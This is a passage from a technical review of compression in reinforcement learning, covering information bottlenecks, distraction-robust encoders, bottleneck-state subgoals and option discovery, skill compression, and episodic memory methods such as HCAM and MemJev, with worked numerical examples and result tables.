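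Another test used six hours of images of a real robot arm, with a television and flashing lights nearby. The arm could be in nine positions, so an ideal code for the position needs at most log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. RepDIB's codes identified the position almost perfectly and contained less information about the background than codes without a bottleneck.

Islam and colleagues tested the cap on a supervised learning task with no rewards, recognising human activities from two cameras and three wearable sensors. Applying the cap only to the combined signals lowered the score of a method called Keyless from 71.83 to 63.22 percent, and that of a second method, HAMLET, from 69.35 to 57.47 percent. Compressing each sensor's signal separately before compressing the combination brought HAMLET's score back to 69.39 percent, so the damage depended on where in the network they placed the cap.

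### Which information carries over to new tasks

A common argument for compression is that an agent with fewer details to rely on will do better on unfamiliar tasks. *A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines when this holds for a policy that trains on several tasks and then performs new ones without further training.

The paper proposes a test of whether two tasks are similar enough for transfer. The test, which needs no trained encoder, compares the probabilities of actions in the two tasks and uses bisimulation distances to compare their rewards and dynamics. After training, a second measure, Latent-Action Divergence, compares action probabilities for the compressed codes to check whether the encoder has preserved behaviour that can transfer.

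The paper also proves that the generalisation error is bounded by "excess information", which is information the code retains that does not help predict the policy's actions. If a code for the T-maze contains one bit for the cue and two for the colour of the walls, and the colour never affects the agent's choice, two of its three bits are excess. An earlier bound by Eysenbach and colleagues grows with all the bits a policy uses, so it would count all three.

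The analysis is theoretical. It offers ideas that researchers could test, but no evidence that agents with less excess information transfer better in practice. Whether information is excess also depends on the current policy, which is a problem for lifelong agents. A later task may need the bits that looked like excess, as with the blue-only task in Colour Rooms. The similarity test could show that the tasks differ, but only once the later task is known.

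Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, study tasks whose hidden conditions change from episode to episode, such as the load a robot is carrying. Their encoder compresses the first few steps of an episode into a code for those conditions. On simulated control tasks with changing physical parameters, their method matched or beat competing methods with less experience and kept working far outside the training conditions. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap from the Information Bottleneck Perspective*, likewise compress a robot's past trajectories into a code for its changeable dynamics, and report that their method generalises better than earlier ones on simulated and real tasks.

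Gu and colleagues also offer a formula for the damage from compressing too much, but it is wrong as stated. In the formula, every discarded bit about the hidden condition increases the chance of misidentifying it, but some information can be discarded without changing that chance. Suppose a robot carries one of two loads, and its first steps make it 90 percent sure which one in half of the episodes and 70 percent sure in the rest. A code that records only the likelier load loses about 0.05 bits, but the chance of error stays at 20 percent. Their proof relies on Fano's inequality, which does give a valid lower bound on the chance of error. With 16 equally likely conditions and a code that carries two bits about them, that chance is at least 1 − (2 + 1)/4 = 25 percent.

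### Rare cues

A penalty on each bit can make an agent ignore a cue that it seldom needs. In the T-maze, suppose the goal is on the right in only 1 percent of episodes. An agent that always turns left earns 0.98 on average, and one that always follows its goal earns 1. Following the goal therefore gains only 0.02 on average, though it uses just 0.081 bits per episode. If the penalty per bit, β, is above about 0.30, the best policy never turns right. When both goals are equally likely, a penalty of β = 0.31 has little effect, and the agent still turns correctly about 99 percent of the time.

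An agent can keep using a rare cue if enough reward depends on it. Each time the cue becomes half as common, that reward has to grow by roughly the penalty for one bit. This increase is modest, so the agent can keep using a vital cue if the training reward reflects the cue's importance and the cue occurs often enough for the agent to learn its value. In a long stream, either condition can fail. RPC's reduced penalty for predictable information does not help here, because a cue that the agent cannot predict incurs the full penalty when it appears.

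### Noise that looks informative

By Schmidhuber's principle, only unexpected inputs can be relevant, but an unexpected input can still be useless. If a screen in the corridor showed one of 256 random pictures at every step, it would add 8 bits of surprise per step, or 80 bits over the ten steps, compared with 2 for the arrows. The first network could never predict the pictures, so it would pass on all ten observations and the second network's task would be no shorter. RPC handles this case better, at least in principle, because its encoder can leave the pictures out of the code, and they then add nothing to the agent's information penalty.

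Noise is a greater problem for agents that explore by seeking surprises. *CIG* (2026) includes tests in which one action changes a random part of the image, such as the colour of some buttons. An agent that gets a bonus for prediction errors can keep pressing the same button instead of exploring the rest of the puzzle, because it cannot predict the next colour. InfoBot's bonus depends on goal information instead of surprise, so the random colours should produce no bonus if the encoder works as intended. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the most informative states for exploration may be the hardest to compress, and suggest that an agent could maximise information while exploring and minimise it when choosing its policy. Such an agent might still get stuck on random changes while exploring if it has no way to recognise noise.

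A penalty on surprise gives the encoder little reason to discard distractions it can easily predict, such as a background video whose frames play in order. *StarWM* (2026) tests agents with such a video and, separately, with visual clutter that has no order in time. Agents trained for 3 million steps with the ordered video, rather than the 1 million used in the other settings, to give learning time to converge. The difference suggests that predictable distractions can be harder to ignore than random ones.

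One remedy is to keep information that helps identify which action the agent took. *TaskSense* (2026) combines such an objective with learned attention to parts of the image. It matches DreamerV3 on standard control tasks and is substantially more robust when natural images move in the background. However, *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) points out that a distraction can still look useful if it happens to change along with things the agent controls. It proposes that the agent deliberately vary its actions and see what responds. This identifies only what the agent can influence, so it would still miss the traffic light mentioned earlier.

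Most of these tests use images, but Freed and colleagues also got good results with VIBES on a simulated 100-link swimmer, whose observations are lists of 401 numbers. Reward alone does not show whether an encoder has removed the noise, so *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) introduces a separate measure of how well the encoder filters out distractions and uses both across 370 task configurations.

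## Doorways and other bottleneck states as subgoals

A penalty on information simplifies each decision, but the agent still makes one at every step. An agent can also compress its behaviour over time by picking a destination and following a learned routine until it arrives. The usual formal version of such a routine is the option, which has an initiation condition that determines where the agent may start it, a policy that chooses the actions, and a termination condition that determines when it ends. When an option ends, a high-level policy picks the next one.

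If an option runs for τ steps, the agent can treat the whole run as one action with the reward

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) R_τ,

and discount everything that follows by γ^τ. A sequence of hundreds of steps may then shrink to a handful of decisions, as Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues explain in *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field. The hard part is finding options worth having. One long-standing approach builds them around bottleneck states, which many routes have to pass.

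### Finding the door

Two rooms of 5 × 5 cells lie side by side, with a single door cell in the middle of the wall between them. An agent moves one cell at a time, left, right, up or down. The shortest route from the top left corner of the left room to the bottom right corner of the right room takes 14 steps. An agent with one option for reaching the door and another for reaching that corner makes two decisions.

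Betweenness measures how much of a bottleneck a state is. For a state v it is

b(v) = Σ w(s, t) σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t),

where the sum runs over all pairs of other states s and t. Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes between the two, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through v. The weight w can be 1 for every pair, or it can be the expected reward on the way from s to t.

The rooms have 50 cells, which form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. In 25 × 25 = 625 of these pairs, the cells are in different rooms, and every route between them goes through the door. No shortest path between the other 600 pairs does, so with equal weights the door's betweenness is 625. The betweenness of the top left corner of the left room is less than 3.

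The cells on either side of the door score slightly higher than the door itself, at about 646 each, because routes that end at the door also count toward their scores. An agent that made a subgoal of every high-scoring state would build three options for one doorway.

Graph cuts give a similar answer. The Q-Cut algorithm of 2002 treats states as points and possible moves as links, each weighted by the probability of the move. It looks for the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates the start from the goal. Cutting one of the rooms down the middle severs five links, and isolating the starting corner severs two, but a cut at the door severs only one. Q-Cut needs a graph of the whole world, while a later method, L-Cut, builds small graphs from the states the agent visited in a single episode.

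The agent can also compare its successful attempts with its failures. To calculate a state's "diverse density", it takes the probability that the state lies on each successful attempt and the probability that it does not lie on each failed one, and multiplies them all together. Klissarov and colleagues estimate these probabilities by the share of an attempt's steps that the agent spends in the state, which can favour states where it lingers. Suppose an agent has made three successful attempts and two failed ones, of 20 steps each. Only the successes crossed the door, once each, so the door scores 0.05³ = 0.000125. If the agent stayed in its starting cell for four steps in every attempt, that cell scores 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.005, about 40 times as much. Recording only whether an attempt visited a state would fix this, since the starting cell would score 0 and the door 1. But the goal would also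 score 1, so the agent would have to exclude it. Another version needs no labels for success and failure, and picks states that the agent keeps visiting while it solves many different tasks.

### What a doorway is good for

Klissarov and colleagues explain how such subgoals can help with exploration, credit assignment (working out which earlier decisions led to a reward) and transfer to new tasks. The two rooms illustrate all three.

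An agent that moves at random from the cell right next to the door takes 100 steps on average to enter the doorway, because it usually wanders off into the room first. If it also has the door option as a fifth choice, as likely as each of the four moves, it reaches the door in at most 11 steps on average from anywhere in the left room. But if the option is also available in the right room, it keeps returning the agent to the door. The agent then has only a 21 percent chance of making seven ordinary moves in a row, the minimum needed to get from the door to the far corner. An option with a badly chosen initiation condition can therefore make exploration worse.

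The two options also speed up credit assignment. If the agent updates the value of every state once per sweep, a reward at the goal takes 14 sweeps to affect the value of the starting corner with single-step actions, but two with the options. Nearby subgoals make mistakes easier to notice. At γ = 0.99, a step in the wrong direction lowers the return by 0.00013 if a reward of 1 is 500 steps away, and by 0.018 if it is 10 steps away.

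The door option transfers because the doorway depends on the walls and not on the reward. If the goal moves to another cell in the right room, the option is as useful as before. InfoBot's decision states instead depend on how a trained agent's actions vary with its goal.

These subgoals help exploration less than they might seem to, because the agent has to find the doorway before it can build the option. Klissarov and colleagues note that some of the classic methods require the agent to solve the task several times first. They add that, in general, researchers do not understand well how aiming for bottlenecks contributes to total reward.

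### Doorways without a list of states

Explicit graphs don't scale to camera images or robot bodies, where the agent almost never sees the same state twice. One alternative is to look for features that change slowly. An agent that wanders at random between two rooms rarely changes rooms, so the room it is in is the slowest feature of its experience, and an option for changing this feature takes the agent through the door. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) applies this idea to Atari games. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns slowly changing features from its observations and builds options that change them. It then uses the experience it gathers with these options to improve the features.

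Shi and Li (2026), in *Topological Necessities*, extract bottlenecks from recordings of other agents. They link neighbouring states from successful recordings into a graph and measure each state's distance to the goal through the graph. States at about the same distance form a shell, and a shell narrower than those before and after it marks a "gate" that every recorded route must cross. Gates from recordings of a simple moving point in a maze also worked unchanged for guiding a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid in the same maze. The humanoid scored 96.1 out of 100.

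They also changed the layout of a maze. When the change left the recordings valid, the method found the same sequence of gates in all 18 cases. When the change made some recorded routes impossible, an agent that kept the old gates scored only 7.3. Finding the gates again from the recordings that were still valid raised the score to 92.0. A lifelong agent can thus reuse its subgoals more safely when its body changes than when the layout of its environment does, and it has to detect when the layout has changed.

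### Working out what was new

Many option-discovery methods use a complete state as a subgoal. This causes no problems in two empty rooms. But if the rooms contain five lamps that switch on and off at random, the agent can stand in the doorway in 32 different states, and it reaches a subgoal that specifies one of them on only one visit in 32 on average. A skill has to ignore such details to be useful elsewhere, which is why Vereecken and colleagues argue that transferring skills requires state abstraction.

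*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) lets the agent work out which details each subgoal should ignore. This resembles merging states, except that the merge applies only to one option's subgoal, and the rest of the agent can still see those details.

A network estimates the novelty of a state as roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to similar states. After each stretch of exploration, the agent checks whether its highest novelty exceeded the running average by more than one standard deviation. If so, it compares the most novel state with one or more low-novelty states from around the same time.

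Next the agent has to find out what made that state novel. An image-processing method first divides the image into candidate features, such as a key or a door. In the simpler test worlds, the agent then resets one feature at a time to its appearance in the dull state and estimates the novelty again. The threshold for including a feature in the subgoal is a drop of 0.1, so a key is included if resetting it lowers the novelty from 1 to 0.1, but a lamp is left out if resetting it lowers the novelty only to 0.98.

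Resetting features one at a time fails when several changed together. Suppose the agent enters a room whose walls and floor both have a new colour, and either change alone would raise the novelty from 0.1 to 1. Resetting either one leaves the novelty high because of the other, so the agent would ignore both. For the more complicated images of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Bagaria and colleagues therefore approximate Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every possible order of adding the features. The walls contribute 0.9 if they are added before the floor and nothing if they are added after it, so their Shapley value is 0.45, and the floor's is the same.

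The agent keeps the features whose contribution is more than one standard deviation above the average for the image. This works when a few features stand out. If the total contribution were split equally among half or more of the features, the agent would keep none of them.

The subgoal classifier then stores only the chosen pieces of the image and checks whether they reappear. In Montezuma's Revenge, an object's box must overlap the stored one by more than 30 percent of their combined area. The classifier serves as the option's termination condition and gives a reward of 1 for success, so the agent can train a policy to reach the subgoal. This process starts from a single example, because the situation has only just occurred for the first time.

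To choose among its options, the agent first estimates how likely each one is to succeed from the current state. In the two simpler worlds it rules out those below a threshold, and in Montezuma's Revenge it gives them less weight. The score of an option o is

U(o) = α × (average reward while running o) + (value of exploring from its subgoal).

The agent picks options with probability proportional to these scores, so with two options that score 3 and 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 75 percent of the time. After reaching the subgoal, it explores from there, which may produce the next spike and the next option.

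### How much the irrelevant detail cost

Bagaria and colleagues tested the method in three environments that the agent sees as images. In MiniGrid-KeyCorridor, the agent must search several rooms, find a key and unlock a door. VisualTaxi is an image version of the Taxi task, on a 10 × 10 grid with eight possible destinations. Neither gives any reward until the whole task is complete. The third environment, Montezuma's Revenge, is a standard test of exploration.

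They compared the method with R2D2 and CFN, neither of which uses options. R2D2 explores by taking occasional random actions, while CFN seeks novelty. A third agent, Pixel Equality, discovered subgoals and learned options as their method does, but required the whole image to match. Over five runs, the agent with selective subgoals had the best final performance in all three worlds. Pixel Equality did better than CFN in MiniGrid but worse in the other two, so options with overly specific subgoals can be worse than no options.

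An agent that rarely reaches its subgoals also explores less, so it may discover worse ones. An experiment in Montezuma's Revenge controlled for this by giving both designs the same set of novel situations and switching off further discovery. The selective agent's final return averaged about 1,100 over four runs, while Pixel Equality's averaged 0.

Pixel Equality is a very strict baseline, though. It requires the squared differences over all pixels to sum to less than 0.01, whereas other methods accept images that a network scores as similar. It also used settings chosen for the selective agent. The experiment shows that matching every detail works poorly, but not how much selective subgoals improve on a more tolerant match of the whole image.

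The method was not very sensitive to its settings. Bagaria and colleagues raised the thresholds for novelty and for selecting features from one standard deviation to two and three, and most combinations still scored over 1,000 in Montezuma's Revenge. A lower threshold for features worked better, which they attribute to classifiers that apply more broadly. In a test of discovery alone, replacing the novelty estimator with another method led to mostly the same features, although the credit was less concentrated.

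Some subgoals were sensible combinations, such as being in a certain room while the key lies in the hallway. Others depended on moving enemies that the agent could not control. A network pretrained on other images divided Montezuma's Revenge into objects, so the agent did not learn its features from its own stream.

### Skills that shorten the record of past behaviour

Instead of asking where an agent should go, one can look at what it has already done and ask which skills would describe it most briefly. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, present a method called LOVE that divides recorded behaviour into skills and minimises

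(average number of skills per recording) × (entropy of the skills),

provided that the skills still reproduce the recorded actions well.

A simple test replaces actions with coloured frames, in sequences of six blocks of three frames. Each block is yellow, blue or green with probability 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If each block is one skill, naming a skill takes 1.52 bits on average (the entropy), so a sequence takes 6 × 1.52 = 9.1 bits. If each frame is a separate skill, the same sequence takes 18 × 1.52 = 27.4 bits. Both sets of skills reproduce the data perfectly, so methods that only try to reproduce the data can settle on useless skills.

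The formula has a weakness at the other extreme. If each of the 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences were one long skill, a recording would need only one skill, at 9.1 bits, the same number of bits as with the sensible blocks. The formula includes the length of the message but not the size of the skill library, so only the limited number of skills in the network prevents it from memorising whole recordings. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the library's length.

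LOVE found sensible skills in 2,000 recorded demonstrations from a grid world where the agent picks up three objects in a given order. The natural skill there is to walk to an object and pick it up. LOVE's boundaries between skills matched the natural ones with an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.32 to 0.36 for two methods without the compression term. Without a minimum skill length, those two methods made every action a skill.

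The agent then had to learn to pick up five objects, with a reward only at the end. With LOVE's skills it earned high returns, while all the other agents earned nothing. When every object gave a reward, an agent using the best competing skills also succeeded eventually, but took more than eight times as many steps. The demonstrations came from a search algorithm and contained few wasted moves. Jiang and colleagues warn that skills learned from ordinary recordings might reproduce noise or unhelpful habits.

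*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to language-model agents and does count the bits needed to store the library. Its method, ReuseRL, translates each successful attempt into a sequence of basic skills, such as "explore" or "take", and stores frequent sequences as phrases in the library. With five basic skills and phrases of up to four skills, storing the phrase "explore, take, transform, deliver" takes 4 log₂ 5 + log₂ 4 = 11.3 bits. An attempt that consists of these four skills takes 9.3 bits without the phrase and 2.6 bits with it. Storing the phrase therefore reduces the total only if at least two such attempts use it.

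The agent does not call these phrases as options. They only affect its training, where a successful attempt earns

1 − λ × (number of phrases needed to describe it) / (maximum number of steps).

If the dictionary contained only single skills, this would just penalize length. Xu and colleagues compared the two penalties in household tasks, cooking and arithmetic puzzles, using models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The figures are success rates in percent.

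| Training | Household, familiar type | Household, new type | Cooking | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 84.3 | 79.9 | 75.0 | 68.5 |
| Penalty on length | 96.4 | 91.8 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| ReuseRL | 97.1 | 93.3 | 81.7 | 80.4 |
| ReuseRL without old successes | 93.6 | 89.6 | 83.5 | 68.9 |

In the household tasks, most of the gain came from discouraging wasted steps. ReuseRL beat the plain length penalty there by one scene out of 140 and two out of 134. The two penalties differed much more in the cooking tasks. Agents trained with the plain length penalty often cooked ingredients that were already cooked, and burned food accounted for 74 percent of their failures, compared with 21 percent under ordinary training.

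The last row of the table covers a store of successes from earlier batches, which normally helps to build the dictionary. The store raised the arithmetic score by more than 11 points but hurt performance in cooking, where the agent solved 9.0 percent of the hard recipes with it and 18.5 percent without it. Easy recipes filled the store, and their phrases crowded out the rarer sequences that hard recipes need.

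Frequency is therefore a risky guide to what an agent should keep. *SkillZip* (2026), a method for shortening the written instructions that some agents accumulate, is allowed to replace repeated passages with a shared one, but never to delete a rule that appears only once.

### When options slow learning down

Every option adds a choice to every decision. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) estimates the difficulty of learning from existing experience as the number of available choices times the average number of decisions in the shortest solution. The analysis covers predictable worlds with a single rewarded goal, so it fits the two rooms. The table applies this estimate with the goal in the bottom right corner of the right room and one added option, "go to the door", available everywhere.

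| Starting cells | Four moves only | Four moves and the door option |
|---|---|---|
| Left room | 4 × 11.2 = 44.8 | 5 × 8 = 40.0 |
| Right room | 4 × 4.17 = 16.7 | 5 × 4.17 = 20.8 |
| Both rooms | 31.0 | 30.6 |

The option cut the random search for the door from at least 100 steps to 11 or fewer, but it hardly changes how hard it is to learn from experience. This agrees with Li and colleagues' general conclusion that skills are better suited to improving exploration than to improving learning from experience.

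They also prove that skills can help less when the solutions to a task have little structure in common. Skills that are fixed sequences of actions can even make learning harder. With four basic actions, every possible set of such skills does so if the solutions are at least 94 percent as varied as random sequences by their measure and no sequence solves two different states. In experiments with four worlds, including a small Rubik's cube, fixed sequences helped less where solutions were less compressible, and so did options learned by LOVE.

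Options learned from reward alone can also degenerate. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (Arumugam, Fan and Liu, 2025) reports that in the widely used option-critic method, options often shrink to single steps or become copies of one another. A single-step option saves the agent no decisions. One remedy penalizes the agent by a small amount η whenever an option ends, so that it switches only if another option is worth at least η more. This is like a penalty per bit, except that it applies to each extra decision.

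The number of options also becomes a problem over a long life. The agent of Bagaria and colleagues never deletes an option. In Montezuma's Revenge, it discards a new candidate if an existing subgoal already applied within a few steps of it, and the number of options levelled off at around 200. That is encouraging, but the game has a fixed set of rooms and objects, and a changing world can keep producing new ones. The agent also picks options in proportion to their scores, so it spends time on weak options that it could spend on good ones. If one option scored 10 and 199 others each scored 1, the agent would choose the best one less than 5 percent of the time.

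Old skills can also fit new circumstances badly. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose practised skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. The robot could learn to open this door only if it can still choose individual movements instead of being restricted to its skills. They also point out that discovering options can take more experience and computation than solving the task directly. Discovering options is therefore worthwhile only if the agent uses them often enough afterwards, which is more likely over a long life with related tasks than in a single task.

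### Directions without a record

An option shortens behaviour and planning but does not store facts for later use. In the corridor with a cue at the entrance, an option for walking to the junction replaces about a hundred decisions with one. The walk is the same whichever way the cue points, so the agent still has to remember the cue.

The agent could instead choose between two options at the entrance, "walk to the end and turn left" and "walk to the end and turn right". The option in progress would then hold the one bit the agent needs. Even with 200 options, this memory holds at most 7.6 bits, and it disappears when the option ends unless the agent records which option it ran.

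The subgoal classifiers of Bagaria and colleagues keep pieces of old images. With them, an agent can recognise that it is holding a key again, but it cannot look up where it found the key last time or what else was in the room, because selecting features removes that detail. To recover it, the agent would need a separate record of the episode and a way to find the right moment in it.

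## Searching a long episode through summaries of its parts

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards mental time travel*, built such a record for reinforcement learning agents. Their Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory (HCAM) stores every step of an episode in chunks and gives each chunk a short summary. To recall something, the agent compares its current situation with the summaries, then reads only the chunks whose summaries match best.

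### From summary to detail

HCAM is an addition to a Transformer, a network that looks up earlier steps through attention. The network turns its current input into a query vector and scores each stored vector by its dot product with the query. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, using a function called softmax, and averages the stored content with those weights. An ordinary Transformer does this for every step in its window. HCAM does it in two stages:

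1. The agent collects the network's internal vectors, one per step, until they fill a chunk of fixed length. In the experiments a chunk had between 2 and 32 steps.
2. It stores the whole chunk, with the average of its vectors as the summary.
3. At each new step, it scores all the summaries against the query, and softmax turns the scores into relevance weights Rᵢ.
4. It takes the k most relevant chunks and applies ordinary attention to the steps inside each one.
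5. It adds up the results, weighted by relevance: Σ Rᵢ × attention(query, chunk i).

The network has four layers, and each runs its own search, so a later layer's search can build on the results of an earlier one. Ordinary attention covers the most recent steps.

Training signals do not flow back into stored chunks, so a reward at the end of an episode can't teach the agent what to store at the start. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also train the network to reconstruct every image and instruction from its internal vectors. Without this training, the agents failed at the ballet and word tasks described below. Unlike an agent with an information bottleneck, this one tries to store everything and selects what to use when it reads from memory.

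### A shorter search of the same store

With 10,000 steps in chunks of 100, a flat search compares the query with all 10,000 steps. HCAM with k = 4 compares it with 100 summaries and then with the 400 steps in the four best-matching chunks, 500 comparisons in total. In general, T steps in chunks of C need T/C + kC comparisons. The total is smallest when C = √(T/k), so chunks of 50 would reduce it to 400. For a million steps, the best chunk length is 500, which needs 4,000 comparisons. If the designer can adjust the chunk length, the number of comparisons therefore grows with the square root of the number of steps.

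HCAM compresses what the agent reads at each decision, but not the stored record, which grows with every step. Each step adds a vector of 512 numbers in each of the four layers, or about 8 KB at four bytes a number. That comes to 82 MB for 10,000 steps and 8 GB for a million, and summaries of 100-step chunks add another 1 percent. Lampinen and colleagues put the practical limit at tens of thousands of steps on the hardware of the time.

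They suggest adding more levels, with summaries of groups of chunks. If every group had ten members, an agent that followed only the best match at each level could reach any of 10,000 steps in 40 comparisons. But a wrong choice at the top level would rule out 9,000 steps, including the one the agent needed.

### Dances, boxes and new words

The main baselines were a gated TransformerXL, which attends to every step in a window of the recent past, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with a fixed-size state. In the ballet task, up to eight dancers each perform a 16-step dance, one after another, and the agent must then go to the dancer who performed a named dance. No single frame is enough to identify a dance. In the box task, three objects jump out of boxes and hide again, and the agent has to look away before it learns which object to find. In the word task, the agent learns names for three new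 objects, completes unrelated distractor tasks, and then has to lift the object named in an instruction.

The figures are percentages of correct choices, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Chance | HCAM | TransformerXL | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballet, 2 dances, 16-step delays | 50 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 97.4 |
| Ballet, 8 dances, 16-step delays | 12.5 | 98.1 | 65.7 | 25.2 |
| Ballet, 8 dances, 48-step delays | 12.5 | 97.2 | 49.2 | 29.7 |
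| Boxes, no delays | 33.3 | 96.7 | 82.2 | 33.2 |
| Boxes, 30-second delays | 33.3 | 91.7 | 46.1 | 34.8 |
| Words, 10 distractor tasks | 33.3 | 93.0 | 76.7 | 21.0 |
| Words from the first of 4 episodes | 33.3 | 82.8 | 49.3 | 19.8 |
| Words from the first of 2 episodes, 5 distractor tasks in each | 33.3 | 71.1 | 48.7 | 22.9 |

The eight-dance ballet with short delays fits entirely within the TransformerXL's window, so the network failed to use information that was available to it. When Lampinen and colleagues restricted the TransformerXL to its 16 best-matching steps, it did no better in the ballet and failed to learn the word task. HCAM's advantage therefore seems to come from reading runs of consecutive steps together, rather than just from reading fewer steps.

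These results are weaker evidence that an agent can find one chunk among a hundred. The longest ballet takes about 460 steps, or 15 chunks of 32. Lampinen and colleagues give k for the main ballet runs as 8 in one place and 16 in another. With either value, the agent read at least half the performance at every step. In extra tests with a single run each, k = 1 worked fairly well in the ballet, but the box task with long delays needed at least 4.

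### Gaps longer than those in training

The table's three results on word learning come from situations the agents had not trained on. In training, they faced at most two distractor tasks between learning a word and using it, and they never had to recall a word from an earlier episode. With 20 distractor tasks, HCAM still did better than chance. The box results don't measure this kind of generalisation, because the 30-second delays also occurred in training.

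Shortly before publication, Lampinen and colleagues found that a bug had given HCAM a much longer window of ordinary attention than they intended. The table shows the corrected word results, which are somewhat lower, but many of the supplementary tests still have the bug.

Recall across episodes is the result that matters most for a lifelong agent. The researchers achieved it without new training, by no longer emptying the memory between episodes. But the agents had stopped learning by then. If the network kept changing, the old chunks would contain vectors from earlier versions of it, and a new query might no longer match them. Schmidhuber's history compression has a similar problem if its predictor keeps learning.

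### Details missing from a summary

Suppose an agent passes a wallet at one of its 10,000 steps and later needs to find it. Its query scores 10 against that step, 0.2 against every step in four other chunks that show a leather sofa, and 0 against the rest. A flat search would give the wallet's step 69 percent of the attention. HCAM summarizes each chunk by averaging its steps' vectors, so a chunk's score is the average of its steps' scores. The wallet's 100-step chunk therefore scores 10/100 = 0.1, and each sofa chunk scores 0.2. With k = 4, the agent searches only the four sofa chunks and misses the wallet. Even if it searched the wallet's chunk, the relevance weight would scale the result down to about 1 percent of its strength.

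Chunks of 10 steps would solve this case, because the wallet would raise its chunk's score to 1, but the agent would have to make 1,040 comparisons. Shorter chunks do not help when the summary lacks the detail. Averages also lose order. In the ballet, the clockwise and anticlockwise circles show the dancer in the same positions equally often, except in one frame out of 16. An average of the frames hardly distinguishes them, so the agent has to read the chunk or rely on higher layers, whose vectors can include information about the preceding steps. Lampinen and colleagues call averaging a relatively naive way to summarise and suggest learning the summaries instead. A learned summary would still have to keep the details that the agent will later look for.

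### One vector for the whole past

*History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Paischer, Adler and colleagues, 2022) introduces HELM, a method that does not search the episode. HELM converts each image into a blend of a language model's word vectors, using a fixed random projection followed by a lookup among those vectors. The language model, which has 257 million parameters and was trained only on Wikipedia text, processes the sequence with its weights frozen. Its latest output, a vector of 1,024 numbers, is the policy's only information about the past. The model can draw on a window of 512 steps to compute this vector, but the policy cannot retrieve a particular moment.

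The advantage is that the agent doesn't have to learn how to remember. In a partly visible maze, HELM reached a return of 0.185 after 2 million steps, compared with 0.05 for an LSTM agent that had to train its memory. But an agent with no memory reached 0.16, and its margin of error overlapped with HELM's. Paischer and colleagues also found that most of five further test worlds needed no memory, although memory helped significantly in four of six more complex games. A follow-up, *Foundation Models for History Compression in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that HELM's vectors can become nearly identical under certain conditions, so the agent can miss small changes that may be crucial.

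### Robots that cannot see what they need

Newer tests use pretrained vision-language models and robots. A robot can do many standard tasks from the current image alone, so these tests are designed to hide information it needs. In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), 80 of 90 manipulation tasks hide the cue the right action depends on, and a policy without history succeeded in only 21 percent of attempts on the 14 tasks it trained on.

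*RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared types of memory on 16 tasks, such as finding a cube under one of several containers that have swapped places. It limited each memory inside the robot's policy to 512 tokens, the same as for the current images. *MemJev* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated several of these tests and added its own type of memory to the comparison. The figures are success rates in percent.

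| What the robot keeps | Dai and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| Fixed-size state inside the policy | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| Its earlier subgoals, in words | 32.7 | 33.8 |
| Selected frames (MemER) | 42.4 | 42.5 |
| Evenly spaced frames | 44.5 | 45.4 |
| Fixed-size state that chooses subgoals (MemJev) | – | 57.3 |

Every method in the table compresses the history, and the best one depends on the task. When the task was to press a button at the moment a moving cube reached its target for, say, the third time, evenly spaced frames gave 42 percent success and subgoals in words gave none. When the task was to put a given number of cubes into a bin, subgoals in words did better, at 52 percent against 40, since a count is easier to put into a sentence than the timing of a movement.

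Like HCAM, *MemER* (2025) keeps parts of the past that the agent can look at again. One model chooses frames to keep, looks back at them and gives instructions to a second model that moves the robot. Frames that the first model doesn't choose are lost, and MemER can't yet delete stored frames that it no longer needs.

MemJev keeps no old frames. It writes every image into matrices of fixed size, and a decision can draw only on these matrices, the instruction and the last eight frames. For each piece of an image, the network computes a key k and a value v and updates a matrix M by

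M ← αM + βk(v − αMᵀk)ᵀ.

The memory currently returns Mᵀk for the key k. The update shrinks the old contents by the factor α and moves the value returned for k towards v by an amount that β controls. Similar keys interfere with each other, which is one way the memory loses old information.

Clearing this state before each decision, so that only the last eight frames remained, reduced success from 57.3 to 26.8 percent. Part of that drop could be because the model wasn't trained to work without the state, but a version trained that way still succeeded only 38.2 percent of the time. In tasks that begin with a video, MemJev chose the right subgoal in at least 94 percent of decisions during the first 6.4 seconds after the video. Between 51 and 65 seconds after it, MemJev was right in 70.6 percent of decisions, compared with 30.6 percent when the state was cleared. The state therefore holds old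 information, though imperfectly. Updating and querying the state took about 110 milliseconds per decision throughout an episode, while the corresponding work in MemER took 1.75 seconds on average and 2.4 seconds near the end.

That a fixed-size state outperformed stored frames is surprising, because such states did poorly in Dai and colleagues' tests, a result they attribute to unstable training. Park and colleagues instead trained their model on questions about past events, such as which cube the robot had picked up, and success fell to 47.6 percent without those questions. The questions came from demonstrations of the same 16 tasks, so the model could learn what would matter later, which a lifelong agent can't count on. MemJev also has 9 billion parameters, while the model in Dai and colleagues' version of MemER has 4 billion. Stored frames still did better on four tasks. When containers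 covered the cubes while the robot pressed a button, MemER later found the right cube in 77 percent of attempts and MemJev in 45 percent.

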